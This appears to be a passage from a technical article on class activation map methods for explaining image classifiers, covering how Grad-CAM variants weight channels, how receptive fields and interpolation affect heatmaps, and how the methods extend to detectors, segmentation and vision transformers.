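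A fair division among channels also doesn't guarantee a fair division among cells. In the position-dependent example, the two channels have exact Shapley values of 3 and 5, the same totals that XGrad-CAM uses, but multiplying each feature map by one weight still puts the peak in the wrong cell.

Integrated Gradients on the feature maps, which Hamilton and colleagues recommend, avoids this by working with positions. It satisfies the axioms of Aumann and Shapley's rule for dividing credit, which increases all the activations together from zero instead of adding players one at a time. In the maximum example, it agrees with HiResCAM and not with the ordinary Shapley value. Someone who chooses a rule because it is "fair" must therefore still decide which notion of fairness to use.

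### Combining maps: Fusion-CAM

Some recent methods combine the maps of existing rules instead of proposing new weights. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, argue that Grad-CAM's maps are precise but incomplete, while Score-CAM's cover more of the object but blur its details. Their method joins the two in three steps:

1. Set the dimmest 10% of pixels in the Grad-CAM heatmap to zero.
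2. Mask the image with each heatmap, measure how much the class score exceeds that of a black image, and use the results as weights to add the heatmaps.
3. Weight the combined map and the Score-CAM map by their own scores, then merge them pixel by pixel, favouring the larger value where they agree and the average where they don't.

For example, if the two values at a pixel are 0.8 and 0.6, their similarity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the result is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. For 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.58. The result is never below the average of the two values, so a false highlight in one map keeps at least half its brightness. Agreement between the two maps is also weak confirmation, because the combined map already contains the Score-CAM map.

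The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images. The time is the average per image over six datasets, on a 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Method | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 42.96 | 0.023 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60 | 27.25 | 39.14 | 0.027 |
| XGrad-CAM | 22.53 | 29.15 | 46.18 | 0.018 |
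| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 43.77 | 3.378 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 47.62 | 0.479 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 47.86 | 3.478 |

Fusion-CAM has the lowest average drop by a wide margin, but that measure again resembles how the method sets its weights. Broad maps also score well on it, since a heatmap that left the whole image visible would have a drop of zero. On the combined insertion and deletion score, Fusion-CAM beats Group-CAM by only 0.24 points and takes about seven times as long.

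Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, because it has a pooled head, but their average drops differ by almost four points. Dekdegue and colleagues may have used an earlier layer, a different head or implementations that departed from the published formulas. The rankings also change with the network. Grad-CAM had a higher average drop than Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 but a lower one on VGG-16 (16.88% compared with 21.10%).

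### Which rule to use

Eshghi and colleagues' August 2026 review sorts its 57 papers into eight groups. Two cover explanations for convolutional networks and transformers. The other six cover gradient-free methods, hybrids of attention and gradients, high-resolution methods, methods for transformer patches, methods that use large pretrained models, and methods that change how a convolutional network is built or trained.

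These categories help readers find a method for a particular task, but some are based on the source of the weights and others on the type of network or the purpose of the map. The high-resolution group, for instance, includes LayerCAM, although it uses gradients, and Finer-CAM, which changes the output being explained. The review's collection does not include XGrad-CAM or HiResCAM. Comparing the methods' formulas and the network's head is more useful for predicting how two maps will differ.

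For the last convolutional layer of a network with a pooled head, CAM is the exact method that takes the least computation. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are reasonable choices there for showing only supporting evidence, for example to outline an object. If the network has one fully connected layer and no pooling, HiResCAM is the clear choice.

None of these methods is exact for VGG-16. HiResCAM is a sensible default because it keeps the differences between positions. Users can check its map by zeroing the brightest cells and running the head again. XGrad-CAM is better suited to comparing the contributions of whole channels. If the gradients are zero because the network is saturated, Integrated Gradients on the feature maps can recover some of the missing evidence.

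Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM suit systems that can't compute gradients, although both need access to the feature maps. Ablation-CAM usually takes less computation, while Score-CAM tests regions of the actual image. If Score-CAM is too slow, Group-CAM did about as well in a seventh of the time in Dekdegue and colleagues' tests. Fusion-CAM is worth the computation mainly when the aim is to cover as much of the object as possible. Eigen-CAM is useful mainly when there is no particular class to explain.

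## Choosing the layer and enlarging the map

Each of these rules gives one number for each cell, or position, in a layer of the network. To make a heatmap of the photograph, a program spreads each number over a patch of the image. Draelos and Carin justify this briefly by saying that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but they do not test this. The structure of the layers supports the claim for the middle of a bright area, but much less for its outline.

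### Why a cell has a place in the image

Convolutional and pooling layers compute each output from a small block of neighbouring positions, repeating the same operation across the whole grid. If an object moves by one stride, which is 16 pixels at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, its activations therefore move by one cell, apart from changes near the edges of the image.

Smaller movements can change the pattern in the output instead of just shifting it. Max pooling over pairs turns the row of pixels [5,3,0,0,0,0] into [5,0,0]. Moving the row's contents two pixels to the right gives [0,5,0], the same pattern one cell along, but moving them one pixel gives [5,3,0], a different pattern.

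Activations move with the object, but that does not determine which patch a cell belongs to. A filter with all its weight in the right-hand column responds one position to the left of the pattern it detects, wherever the pattern appears in the image. Such offsets could add up over thirteen convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues expect only that a unit responds to a pattern somewhere within its receptive field. Drawing the activation over the middle of that field also requires that the pixels near the middle have the most influence.

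### Calculating stride, receptive field and centre

Three numbers describe how a layer's grid lies over the image: the stride, the width of the receptive field and the position of the first cell's centre. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives such formulas and comes with software that applies them. For a layer whose filter or pooling block has width k, moves s positions at a time and has p positions of padding (zeros added around the edge),

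stride = previous stride × s

receptive field = previous receptive field + (k − 1) × previous stride

first centre = previous first centre + ((k − 1)/2 − p) × previous stride.

The calculation starts at the pixels, with a stride of 1, a receptive field of 1 and a first centre of 0.5, the middle of the first pixel.

VGG-16 has only convolutional and max pooling layers before its head. The convolutional layers use 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time, with one position of padding. Each layer widens the receptive field by twice the current stride and changes nothing else. The max pooling layers use 2 by 2 blocks without padding. Each widens the receptive field by one stride, moves the first centre by half a stride and then doubles the stride. The table shows the result at the last convolutional layer of each block, for an image 224 pixels wide.

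| Block | Grid | Stride | Receptive field | First centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 | 8 |

In the last block, the centres lie at 8, 24, 40 and so on up to 216. These are exactly the middles of the patches when the image is cut into a 14 by 14 grid of equal squares, so judging by the centres alone, each value belongs over its own patch.

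Each patch is 16 pixels wide, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide and covers about 150 times the area. The activations behind a single bright patch can therefore depend on much of the photograph. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells are offset by 16 pixels, so they overlap by 180 pixels in that direction.

In some networks, even the centres of the grid cells don't line up with the centres of equal patches of the image. In PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, the padding of the stride-2 layers puts the centres of the 7 by 7 grid at 0.5, 32.5 and so on up to 192.5, while the centres of seven equal patches are at 16, 48 and so on up to 208. A heatmap drawn over equal patches therefore sits about half a cell too far down and to the right.

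### The effective receptive field

A cell's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect it, however slightly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied how this influence varies across the field, and called the part with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. But *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the same term for the whole region that can affect a neuron.

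Luo and colleagues explain the spread by counting paths. In one dimension, a unit on top of three layers with filters of width 3 has a receptive field of seven pixels. From one end of the field to the other, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit, 27 in total. If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has seven times the influence of the pixels at the ends.

With more layers, the distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and filters of width k, its standard deviation is

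√(n × (k² − 1) / 12).

With filters of width 3, going from 5 to 20 layers widens the receptive field from 11 to 41 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, from about 1.8 to 3.7. The influential part's share of the receptive field therefore falls as one over the square root of the depth.

The proof covers linear networks, including those with random weights if the variance of the gradient is used instead of the gradient itself. Extending it to ReLUs requires further assumptions about independence. Luo and colleagues tested the theory by setting the gradient to 1 at the central output and 0 at the others, then backpropagating to the pixels. In networks with random weights, the gradient at the pixels was close to Gaussian in shape. Its width grew as depth to the power of 0.56, where the theory predicts 0.5.

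Training enlarged the effective field in two ResNets studied by Luo and colleagues. The first learned to label every pixel of street scenes in CamVid, a set of driving footage. Its top layer had a stride of 16 and a receptive field of 505 pixels, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. The second classified CIFAR-10 images. Its receptive field was 74 pixels wide, but even after training its effective field did not fill the 32 by 32 image.

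This fairly directly supports drawing a cell's value at its centre, but the position remains imprecise, because 150 pixels at a stride of 16 span about nine cells. Karjauv's experiment with a ResNet-50 also supports drawing the value at the centre, since covering the object only modestly affected what the network recognised at the background cells.

### Where the correspondence weakens

The effective field depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture, according to *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), which describes a convolutional network that estimates radar images from satellite data. It also depends on the input, because different images activate different ReLUs. Users therefore cannot look up a fixed size for it. Luo and colleagues mostly present averages, and in a single photograph a distant patch can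 matter more than the average suggests.

Very large receptive fields allow more of this. In PyTorch's ResNet-50, the recurrences give a receptive field of 427 pixels at the last convolutional layer, almost twice the width of the image. Nearly every cell can in principle respond to the whole image, and only the learned weights keep its evidence local.

Padding can also make a cell's activations depend partly on its distance from the edge of the image. The zeros around the edge look different from a picture, so a filter can detect them, and later layers can pass this information inwards. In VGG-16, only the four central cells have receptive fields that fit entirely inside the image, so padding can affect the other 192.

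A channel could therefore come to encode position, for example by responding in the upper half of every image. Moving an object would then change the activations as well as their place in the grid. If that channel had a large weight for the class, the heatmap would be bright at the top whatever the image showed there. One way to check is to run the network on an image of a single colour. Without padding, a convolutional network would produce the same activations in every cell, so any variation comes from the padding.

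### Later layers or earlier ones

An earlier layer has a finer grid and narrower receptive fields, so its maps can locate evidence more precisely. In VGG-16, moving back one block gives four times as many cells and less than half the receptive field. But the activations in early layers mostly represent edges and textures, which occur in objects of many classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps get progressively worse at earlier layers because units there have smaller receptive fields and respond only to local features. They show this for "tiger cat" in AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located the cat and the dog throughout the last group of blocks, which share a grid size. The maps changed little between most adjacent layers, but they were much worse just before a downsampling step than just after it. At still earlier layers, Grad-CAM failed to locate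 the right animal. Results were similar for 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets.

These are judgements about a few pictures, but later measurements support them. In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) computed maps after the fourth, third and second max pooling layers of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. The table shows the average drop (lower is better) over 2,000 ImageNet images when they blurred the half of each image that the map marked as less important.

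| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.53 | 72.89 | 83.80 |
| Score-CAM | 32.63 | 51.24 | 57.06 |
| LayerCAM | 24.25 | 27.32 | 30.76 |

At early layers, Grad-CAM deteriorates badly, while LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, deteriorates much less. Part of Grad-CAM's problem therefore comes from giving each channel a single weight. Suppose an early channel detects fur and has an activation of 2 on both a cat and a dog. For the class "cat", its gradient might be 1 on the cat and −0.8 on the dog. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.1 and highlights both animals equally. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 2 on the cat and −1.6 on the dog.

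An early layer is still a risky choice for HiResCAM, even though it also keeps the gradients separate. Its proof covers only the last convolutional layer, the neglected bias terms are larger in shallow layers, and the gradient gets noisier as it passes through more of the network.

Another way to get a finer grid is to change the network. Zhou and colleagues found that localisation improved when the last convolutional layer had a higher resolution. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, had a top-5 localisation error of 49.34%, while their modified version, with a 14 by 14 grid, had an error of 43.00%. The original classified images better, and they attribute its worse localisation to the coarser grid.

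The comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid, because the modified network also had fewer of the original layers, an added convolutional layer and extra training. Dividing by the share of images with the right class among the top five removes the effect of classification. After this adjustment, the original GoogLeNet drew a good box in 57.1% of cases and the modified one in 65.7%. The modified AlexNet and VGG, with grids of 13 by 13 and 14 by 14, reached 64.9% and 62.5%. Three quite different networks with finer grids all did better than the one with the coarse grid, which makes Zhou and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although all three also had the added layer and the extra training.

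For a standard classifier, the last convolutional layer is the sensible default, but programs can differ in which layer they treat as the last. VGG-16's final max pooling reduces the grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7, so a program that reads the feature maps after this pooling starts with only a quarter as many cells.

### Stretching a row from two cells to four pixels

The usual way to enlarge a coarse map is bilinear interpolation, and programs differ in where they place the cells. The HiResCAM map in the two-channel example was [[6,1],[1,0]]. Stretching its top row, [6,1], to four pixels shows the two common conventions:

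- Half-pixel centres treat each cell as a block two pixels wide and put its value in the middle of the block. The first two pixels lie a quarter of a cell on either side of the first centre. The result is 6, 4.75, 2.25, 1.
- Aligned corners put the first cell's value on the first pixel and the last cell's value on the last pixel, with equal steps in between. The result is 6, 4.33, 2.67, 1.

With half-pixel centres, the first pixel lies before the first cell's centre, so the program uses that cell's value, 6. The second pixel is a quarter of the way from the first cell's centre to the second's, which gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75.

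On VGG-16, half-pixel centres put the values at 8, 24 and so on, which match the centres from the recurrence. Aligned corners stretch the grid outwards and put the first value at 0.5, which is 7.5 pixels from its correct position. When 14 cells become 224 pixels, aligned corners also make an edge cell contribute only about half as much to the total brightness of its row as a cell further in. Half-pixel centres give all cells equal influence when the enlargement is by a whole number, so the heatmap has the same average as the coarse map.

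These differences are small compared with a receptive field of 196 pixels. They matter more when someone compares two programs' outputs pixel by pixel or draws boxes whose edges depend on a threshold.

### What enlargement cannot add

Interpolation adds no information about the network, whichever convention a program uses. For a 14 by 14 map, the program calculates all 50,176 values in the heatmap from the map's 196. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues note in *CAMERAS* that interpolation generates 99.9% of the values in a heatmap from a ResNet's 7 by 7 grid.

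The smooth, rounded shape of a heatmap therefore comes from the enlargement. A single bright cell becomes a soft blob whatever the shape of the object beneath it, so if the blob's edge follows the edge of a dog, that isn't evidence that the network found the dog's outline. Bilinear interpolation can't create a new maximum between cells, so the brightest point of the heatmap is always at a cell's centre or, near the border, on the pixels beside it. Drawing each cell as a plain square would look cruder but show the actual resolution.

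### ReLU and rescaling as display choices

Draelos and Carin describe the ReLU and the rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 as steps that make a map easier to look at. These steps change what a viewer can conclude from the map, even though they don't affect how the network computed its score.

The ReLU hides evidence against the class. In the signed map [[−3,5],[3,1]] from the CAM example, it sets the top-left cell to zero, although that cell lowered the score by as much as the bottom-left cell raised it. If every cell is negative, the whole map becomes zero and can't be rescaled. The viewer can't tell such a map from one where the gradients vanished. Plotting the signed map with one colour for positive values, another for negative ones and a neutral colour at zero avoids both problems.

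The order of the ReLU and the enlargement also matters. For example, a row [6,−2] can be enlarged to four pixels with half-pixel centres. Applying the ReLU first gives [6,0], which becomes 6, 4.5, 1.5, 0 when enlarged. Enlarging first gives 6, 4, 0, −2, which becomes 6, 4, 0, 0 after the ReLU. The highlighted area is smaller in the second case because the negative cell lowers the values of the pixels beside it.

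After rescaling, a heatmap no longer shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose another class had the map [[0.06,0.01],[0.01,0]]. Its cells add up to 0.08 instead of 8, but dividing each map by its maximum turns both into roughly [[1,0.17],[0.17,0]], so the heatmaps look identical. The same can happen with two images of the same class, one with strong evidence and one with almost none. Writing the score and the largest value beside the heatmap restores the missing information. To compare several maps, you can divide them all by the same number.

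Programs also differ in how they rescale the map. Some divide by the maximum, and others subtract the minimum first, then divide by the new maximum. For the first class's CAM, [[6,4],[1,5]], the first method gives about [[1,0.67],[0.17,0.83]]. The second gives [[1,0.6],[0,0.8]], so the bottom-left cell, which supported the class, looks as if it contributed nothing.

### Detail from earlier layers

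Since interpolation can't supply detail, some methods look for it elsewhere in the network. *Poly-CAM* combines the class information of the last layer with the finer grids of earlier ones. It starts with an ordinary coarse map and repeats three steps until the map is as large as the image:

1. Enlarge the current map to the grid of the next earlier layer with a finer resolution.
2. Compute a map at that layer, and divide each value by the average of the block around it.
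3. Multiply the two maps position by position.

Suppose the current row is [6,1] and the earlier layer's row is [3,1,2,2]. Both pairs in the earlier row average 2, so the second step gives [1.5,0.5,1,1]. The enlarged row is [6,4.75,2.25,1], and the product is about [9,2.4,2.25,1]. The left half still has most of the total, as in the coarse map, but it is now concentrated on the first pixel.

Dividing by the block average limits the earlier layer to distributing the value within a small area. Without this division, a strongly textured background could get higher values than a faint object. But the division also gives faint variations the same influence as strong ones if their proportions are the same.

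*Poly-CAM* takes its channel weights from masked images instead of gradients, and it needs these weights at every layer it uses. The five layers it uses in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total, so the simplest variant needs 1,472 masked images for one heatmap. The variant that combines showing and hiding regions needs twice as many.

The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on 2,000 ImageNet images, where higher is better. Zoom-CAM multiplies gradients by activations at many layers and merges the results.

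| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, combined weights | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Poly-CAM beats Grad-CAM on both networks, but it only matches Zoom-CAM on VGG-16 and has only a small lead on ResNet-50. The maps differ more in appearance. Poly-CAM highlights the threads of a spider's web, the pipes of an organ and the spots of a salamander. In a photograph of oranges with a smile drawn on them, it highlights the oranges but not the smile.

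The Poly-CAM paper describes looking at the maps as the best way to compare methods. That is risky here because the fine detail comes from early activations, which respond to edges and textures whether or not the network used them to predict the class. In the paper's own test, maps from a single early layer highlighted elements all over the image, which shows how little class information those layers contain by themselves. The class-specific part of a Poly-CAM map still comes largely from the coarse grid. The maps did change when the network's weights were randomised, so the method does more than trace edges.

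### Detail from larger copies of the image

CAMERAS stays at the last convolutional layer and enlarges the image instead. Convolutional networks accept larger inputs, and a 1,000-pixel image gives a ResNet a grid of about 32 by 32 cells instead of 7 by 7. CAMERAS runs the network on copies of the image at several sizes up to that one and keeps only the copies that leave the predicted class unchanged. It enlarges each copy's feature maps and gradients to the size of the original image and averages them over the copies. It then multiplies the average gradient by the average activation at each pixel, adds up the channels, and applies the usual ReLU and rescaling.

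Jalwana and colleagues argue that multiplying each gradient by its own activation, as HiResCAM does, is harmful at a single scale because gradients are so sensitive to small changes. Averaging over several scales is meant to keep the detail and reduce the noise. But for a ResNet with its usual pooled head, the gradient at the last layer is the same in every cell of a channel, so it contains no detail or noise. CAMERAS then amounts to averaging the CAMs of the enlarged copies, apart from a constant factor, and any improvement comes from running the network on larger images.

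They evaluated it with the original pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map lies on the right object. These are the percentages for the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and the validation set of COCO, whose photographs contain many, often small, objects.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
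| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

The gain is large for ResNet-50 on COCO and close to nothing for VGG-16. That would make sense if the main benefit was a finer grid, since a 7 by 7 grid is especially poor for locating small objects. But the test uses only one point per map, so it can't confirm the fine detail that distinguishes CAMERAS from other methods.

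Jalwana and colleagues proposed a further measure for that, which divides the class's probability on the masked image by the map's average brightness. On a ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33. A map can improve this score just by highlighting less, as long as the network still recognises the object.

More fundamentally, the map no longer describes a single computation. Jalwana and colleagues argue that a larger grid makes interpolation more accurate. That is true if both grids sample the same signal, but the feature maps of an enlarged image are not finer samples of the original ones. When a dog is enlarged fourfold, less of it fits into each receptive field, so the network may recognise the ear in the large copy and the whole head in the original. Requiring the same predicted class limits the discrepancy, but the network can predict the same class from different evidence.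 CAMERAS is useful for finding which details a network can use, but less reliable for showing which ones it used in the original image.

### Passing the scores back to finer layers

Qiu and colleagues trace the original computation further back. Their method, FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM), multiplies each feature map of the last layer by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight but keeps the channels separate. It then passes each value back to the units in the previous layer that produced it, and repeats this until it reaches the desired grid or the pixels. Finally, it adds up the channels and applies the ReLU.

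The rule for passing values back comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that traces a score from the output to the pixels. Each unit divides its value among its inputs in proportion to activation times positive weight, just as c-MWP divides probabilities. The finer map has the same total as the coarse one, and its detail follows the network's connections.

On the average-drop test above, FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights scored 18.69 on the 14 by 14 grid, 19.55 on the 28 by 28 and 19.65 on the 56 by 56. Grad-CAM itself scored between 44 and 84 at those layers. At pixel level, under slightly different rules, FG-CAM scored 16.81 and LRP scored 25.48.

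These comparisons may overstate how well FG-CAM works in practice. Qiu and colleagues compare it with Grad-CAM at earlier layers, where Grad-CAM is known to work badly, but not at the last layer, where people normally use it. They also tested only one network. FG-CAM's scores hardly change between a grid of 196 cells and one of 3,136, so sixteen times as many cells made the map no better at identifying the important half of the image. Qiu and colleagues present this stability as a strength because other methods get worse.

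The rule also ignores negative weights, so a pixel that mattered by suppressing a feature gets no credit or blame through that connection. The division is therefore a convention, like the division of a score among the cells of a nonlinear head. The finer map also keeps any errors in the coarse one, so if Grad-CAM gave a channel the wrong weight, FG-CAM traces the wrong value back to the pixels in more detail.

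A variant keeps only the strongest patterns that the weighted feature maps have in common before passing them back. On 500 images with a single box each, this raised the share of the map's brightness inside the box from about 51% to 65% on the finest of the three grids. On the 2,000 images used for the insertion and deletion tests, both scores rose, and the difference between them fell slightly, from 0.494 to 0.486. The simplified maps were clearly better at locating the object, but judging by that difference, they were no better at showing what the network used.

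## Other outputs, and vision transformers

The method behind these maps also works for outputs other than class scores and for networks without convolutions. It requires only that the network compute a single number that backpropagation can differentiate and have a layer whose units form a grid over the image.

Eshghi and colleagues list several candidates for the number that a heatmap explains: a class score, a class probability, a detector's output for one box, and the similarity between an image and a piece of text. Changing the number can change the heatmap even if the network, the layer and the weighting rule stay the same.

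### The score or the probability

The softmax divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Writing sc for the score of class c and pc for its probability, taking logarithms gives

log(pc) = sc − log(exp(s1) + exp(s2) + …).

Let gc be the gradient of sc. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

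gradient of pc = pc × (gc − (p1 × g1 + p2 × g2 + …)).

The average includes the chosen class itself. Separating it from the others gives

gradient of pc = pc × (1 − pc) × (gc − average gradient of the other classes),

where each of the other classes counts in proportion to its probability. A map of the probability therefore shows what favours the class over its rivals, while a map of the score shows what supports it.

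In the two-channel example with a pooled head, two classes had scores of 4 and 1.5 and CAMs of [[6,4],[1,5]] and [[−3,5],[3,1]]. If these are the only classes, their probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. Up to a constant factor, the map of the first class's probability is the difference between the CAMs, [[9,−1],[−2,4]]. After the ReLU and rescaling, this map becomes [[1,0],[0,0.44]], while the map of the class's score becomes [[1,0.67],[0.17,0.83]]. The top-right cell disappears from the probability map because it supports the second class slightly more than the first.

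The factor pc × (1 − pc) shrinks as the network becomes more confident. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Rescaling removes the factor, but rounding errors can affect very small gradients. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, and the chosen class's part of the gradient becomes zero.

The log-odds, log(pc / (1 − pc)), avoid this. Their gradient is the same comparison without the shrinking factor, if the program computes them from the scores. With two classes, they equal s1 − s2.

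Such comparisons also avoid the ambiguity that Oh and Noh found in CAMs, but they hide evidence that the classes share. If a network gives two breeds of dog similar probabilities, the probability map for one breed may leave out most of the dog.

For networks with sigmoid outputs, the choice makes no difference to the heatmap, since each probability depends only on its own score.

### Comparing similar classes on purpose

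The softmax determines which classes are compared and how much weight each gets. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose instead. The paper starts with a photograph of a blue grosbeak. Grad-CAM's maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala", another blue bird, are nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores, even though the species differ mainly in their wings.

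Finer-CAM replaces the score of class c with sc − γ × sd, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of a difference subtract, so each channel's weight becomes

weight = (Grad-CAM weight for c) − γ × (Grad-CAM weight for d).

With γ = 0, this is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes. In the example, comparing the first class with the second at γ = 0.6 gives [[7.8,1],[−0.8,4.4]].

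Subtracting the finished heatmaps gives a different result. The ReLU has already set the second class's −3 in the top-left cell to zero, so that cell would get 6 instead of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting heatmaps also produced noisier pictures.

The Finer-CAM paper tested the method on classifiers for birds, cars, aircraft and fish. Each classifier was a linear layer on top of the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The test masked the pixels in the brightest 5% of the heatmap, then measured how much more the correct class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. The table shows this relative drop without and with Finer-CAM's comparison. Higher is better.

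| Method | Birds-525 | CUB-200 (birds) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| LayerCAM | 0.186 → 0.201 | 0.106 → 0.110 | 0.059 → 0.064 |
| Score-CAM | 0.151 → 0.163 | 0.090 → 0.098 | 0.051 → 0.054 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the measure scores the same contrast that Finer-CAM computes. On Birds-525, Grad-CAM scored 0.198 when its target was compared only with the runner-up, and 0.174 when it was compared only with the fourth-ranked class or not compared at all. The ordinary deletion score, which measures only the correct class, hardly changed. With Grad-CAM, it improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on Birds-525 and stayed at 0.024 on the other two datasets.

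Finer-CAM is therefore useful for asking what separates two species, but these results don't show that it explains a single class score better. For one yellow bird, the map highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which similar species was the reference.

### Boxes, segmented pixels and words

An object detector proposes many boxes and gives each one class scores and coordinates. To explain a detection, the program finds the proposal it came from and differentiates that proposal's class score. The gradient doesn't need to pass through the step that discards overlapping duplicates, because that step only selects boxes. Differentiating a coordinate instead of the class score shows what moves one edge of the box.

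A segmentation network outputs a score for every class at every pixel. The user picks a set of pixels, such as everything the network labelled "road" or one doubtful pixel at the kerb, and adds up their scores for one class. The set stays fixed during backpropagation. Because the sum covers the whole region, evidence that raises some pixels' scores and lowers others' can cancel out.

A captioning network produces one word at a time, with a score for every word in its vocabulary. To explain one word, the program differentiates that word's score while keeping the preceding words fixed. To explain the whole caption, it can differentiate the sum of the words' log-probabilities. Some words are almost entirely predictable from the ones before them, such as "of" after "in front", but rescaling can still produce a vivid heatmap for them. Recomputing the word's score with a blank image shows how much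 the image mattered.

Averaging the gradient over the whole grid works poorly for explaining the score of a single box or pixel, which usually depends on only a small part of the grid. If an image contains two dogs, the score of the left dog's box may have nonzero gradients only in the left dog's cells. Grad-CAM still weights the whole of a dog-detecting channel by the average gradient, so both dogs can appear equally bright, whereas HiResCAM would highlight only the left one.

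The problem shrinks when the target covers more of the image. If the target is the summed score of all the dog pixels, both dogs would have gradients and both should appear in the map. For a single box or pixel, keeping the gradient at each position is safer.

### Cutting an image into tokens

Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer (ViT) gets the required grid by cutting the image into patches. ViT-B/16, a standard version, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the classifier, making 197 tokens in total.

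The tokens pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer lets every token collect information from all the others. The layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. It measures how well a token's query matches every token's key, and a softmax turns these matches into attention weights. The token then receives the weighted average of all the tokens' values. After the attention layer, a small network processes each token separately. Both steps begin with a normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers, and end by adding their result to the token as it was before normalisation.

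To make feature maps, a program drops the class token and arranges the remaining 196 tokens in their original order in a 14 by 14 grid. This is the same size as the last convolutional grid of VGG-16. Each token's 768 numbers become the values of 768 channels at its position in the grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) that this rearrangement does not show that the network still treats the tokens as a picture.

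### Why the last layer can give a blank map

In a standard ViT, the classifier uses only the class token after the last block. Changing a patch token at that point cannot change the score, so the score's gradient with respect to that token is zero. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average of these 196 zero gradients, so the map is blank.

The same is true of most of the last block. After its attention layer, the block processes each token separately, so the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token. They last influence it in the attention layer, whose input is the output of the block's first normalisation. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore compute Grad-CAM on that output, as does the widely used library pytorch-grad-cam.

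At this layer, averaging the gradients removes information about how much the class token attended to each patch. Suppose it gives two patches attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With a weight of 1, the first patch would add 1 to the score and the second would add 3, so they actually contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the attention weights are held fixed, the patches' gradients are in the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Grad-CAM replaces both with the mean, 0.5, and gives the patches 0.5 and 1.5. The second patch looks more important, although it contributed less. Using each patch's own gradient would recover 0.8 and 0.6. In a real block, the tokens also affect the attention weights, so this way of splitting the score between patches is not exact.

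Another way to avoid a blank map is to weight the patch tokens' channels by the class token's gradient. This produces a map even after the last block, but it applies the classifier's weights to tokens that the classifier doesn't take as input. The map shows which patch tokens resemble the class, not which ones affected the score.

Some transformers, such as Swin, average their final grid instead of using a class token. If a single linear layer follows, CAM splits the score exactly among the cells, as in a ResNet.

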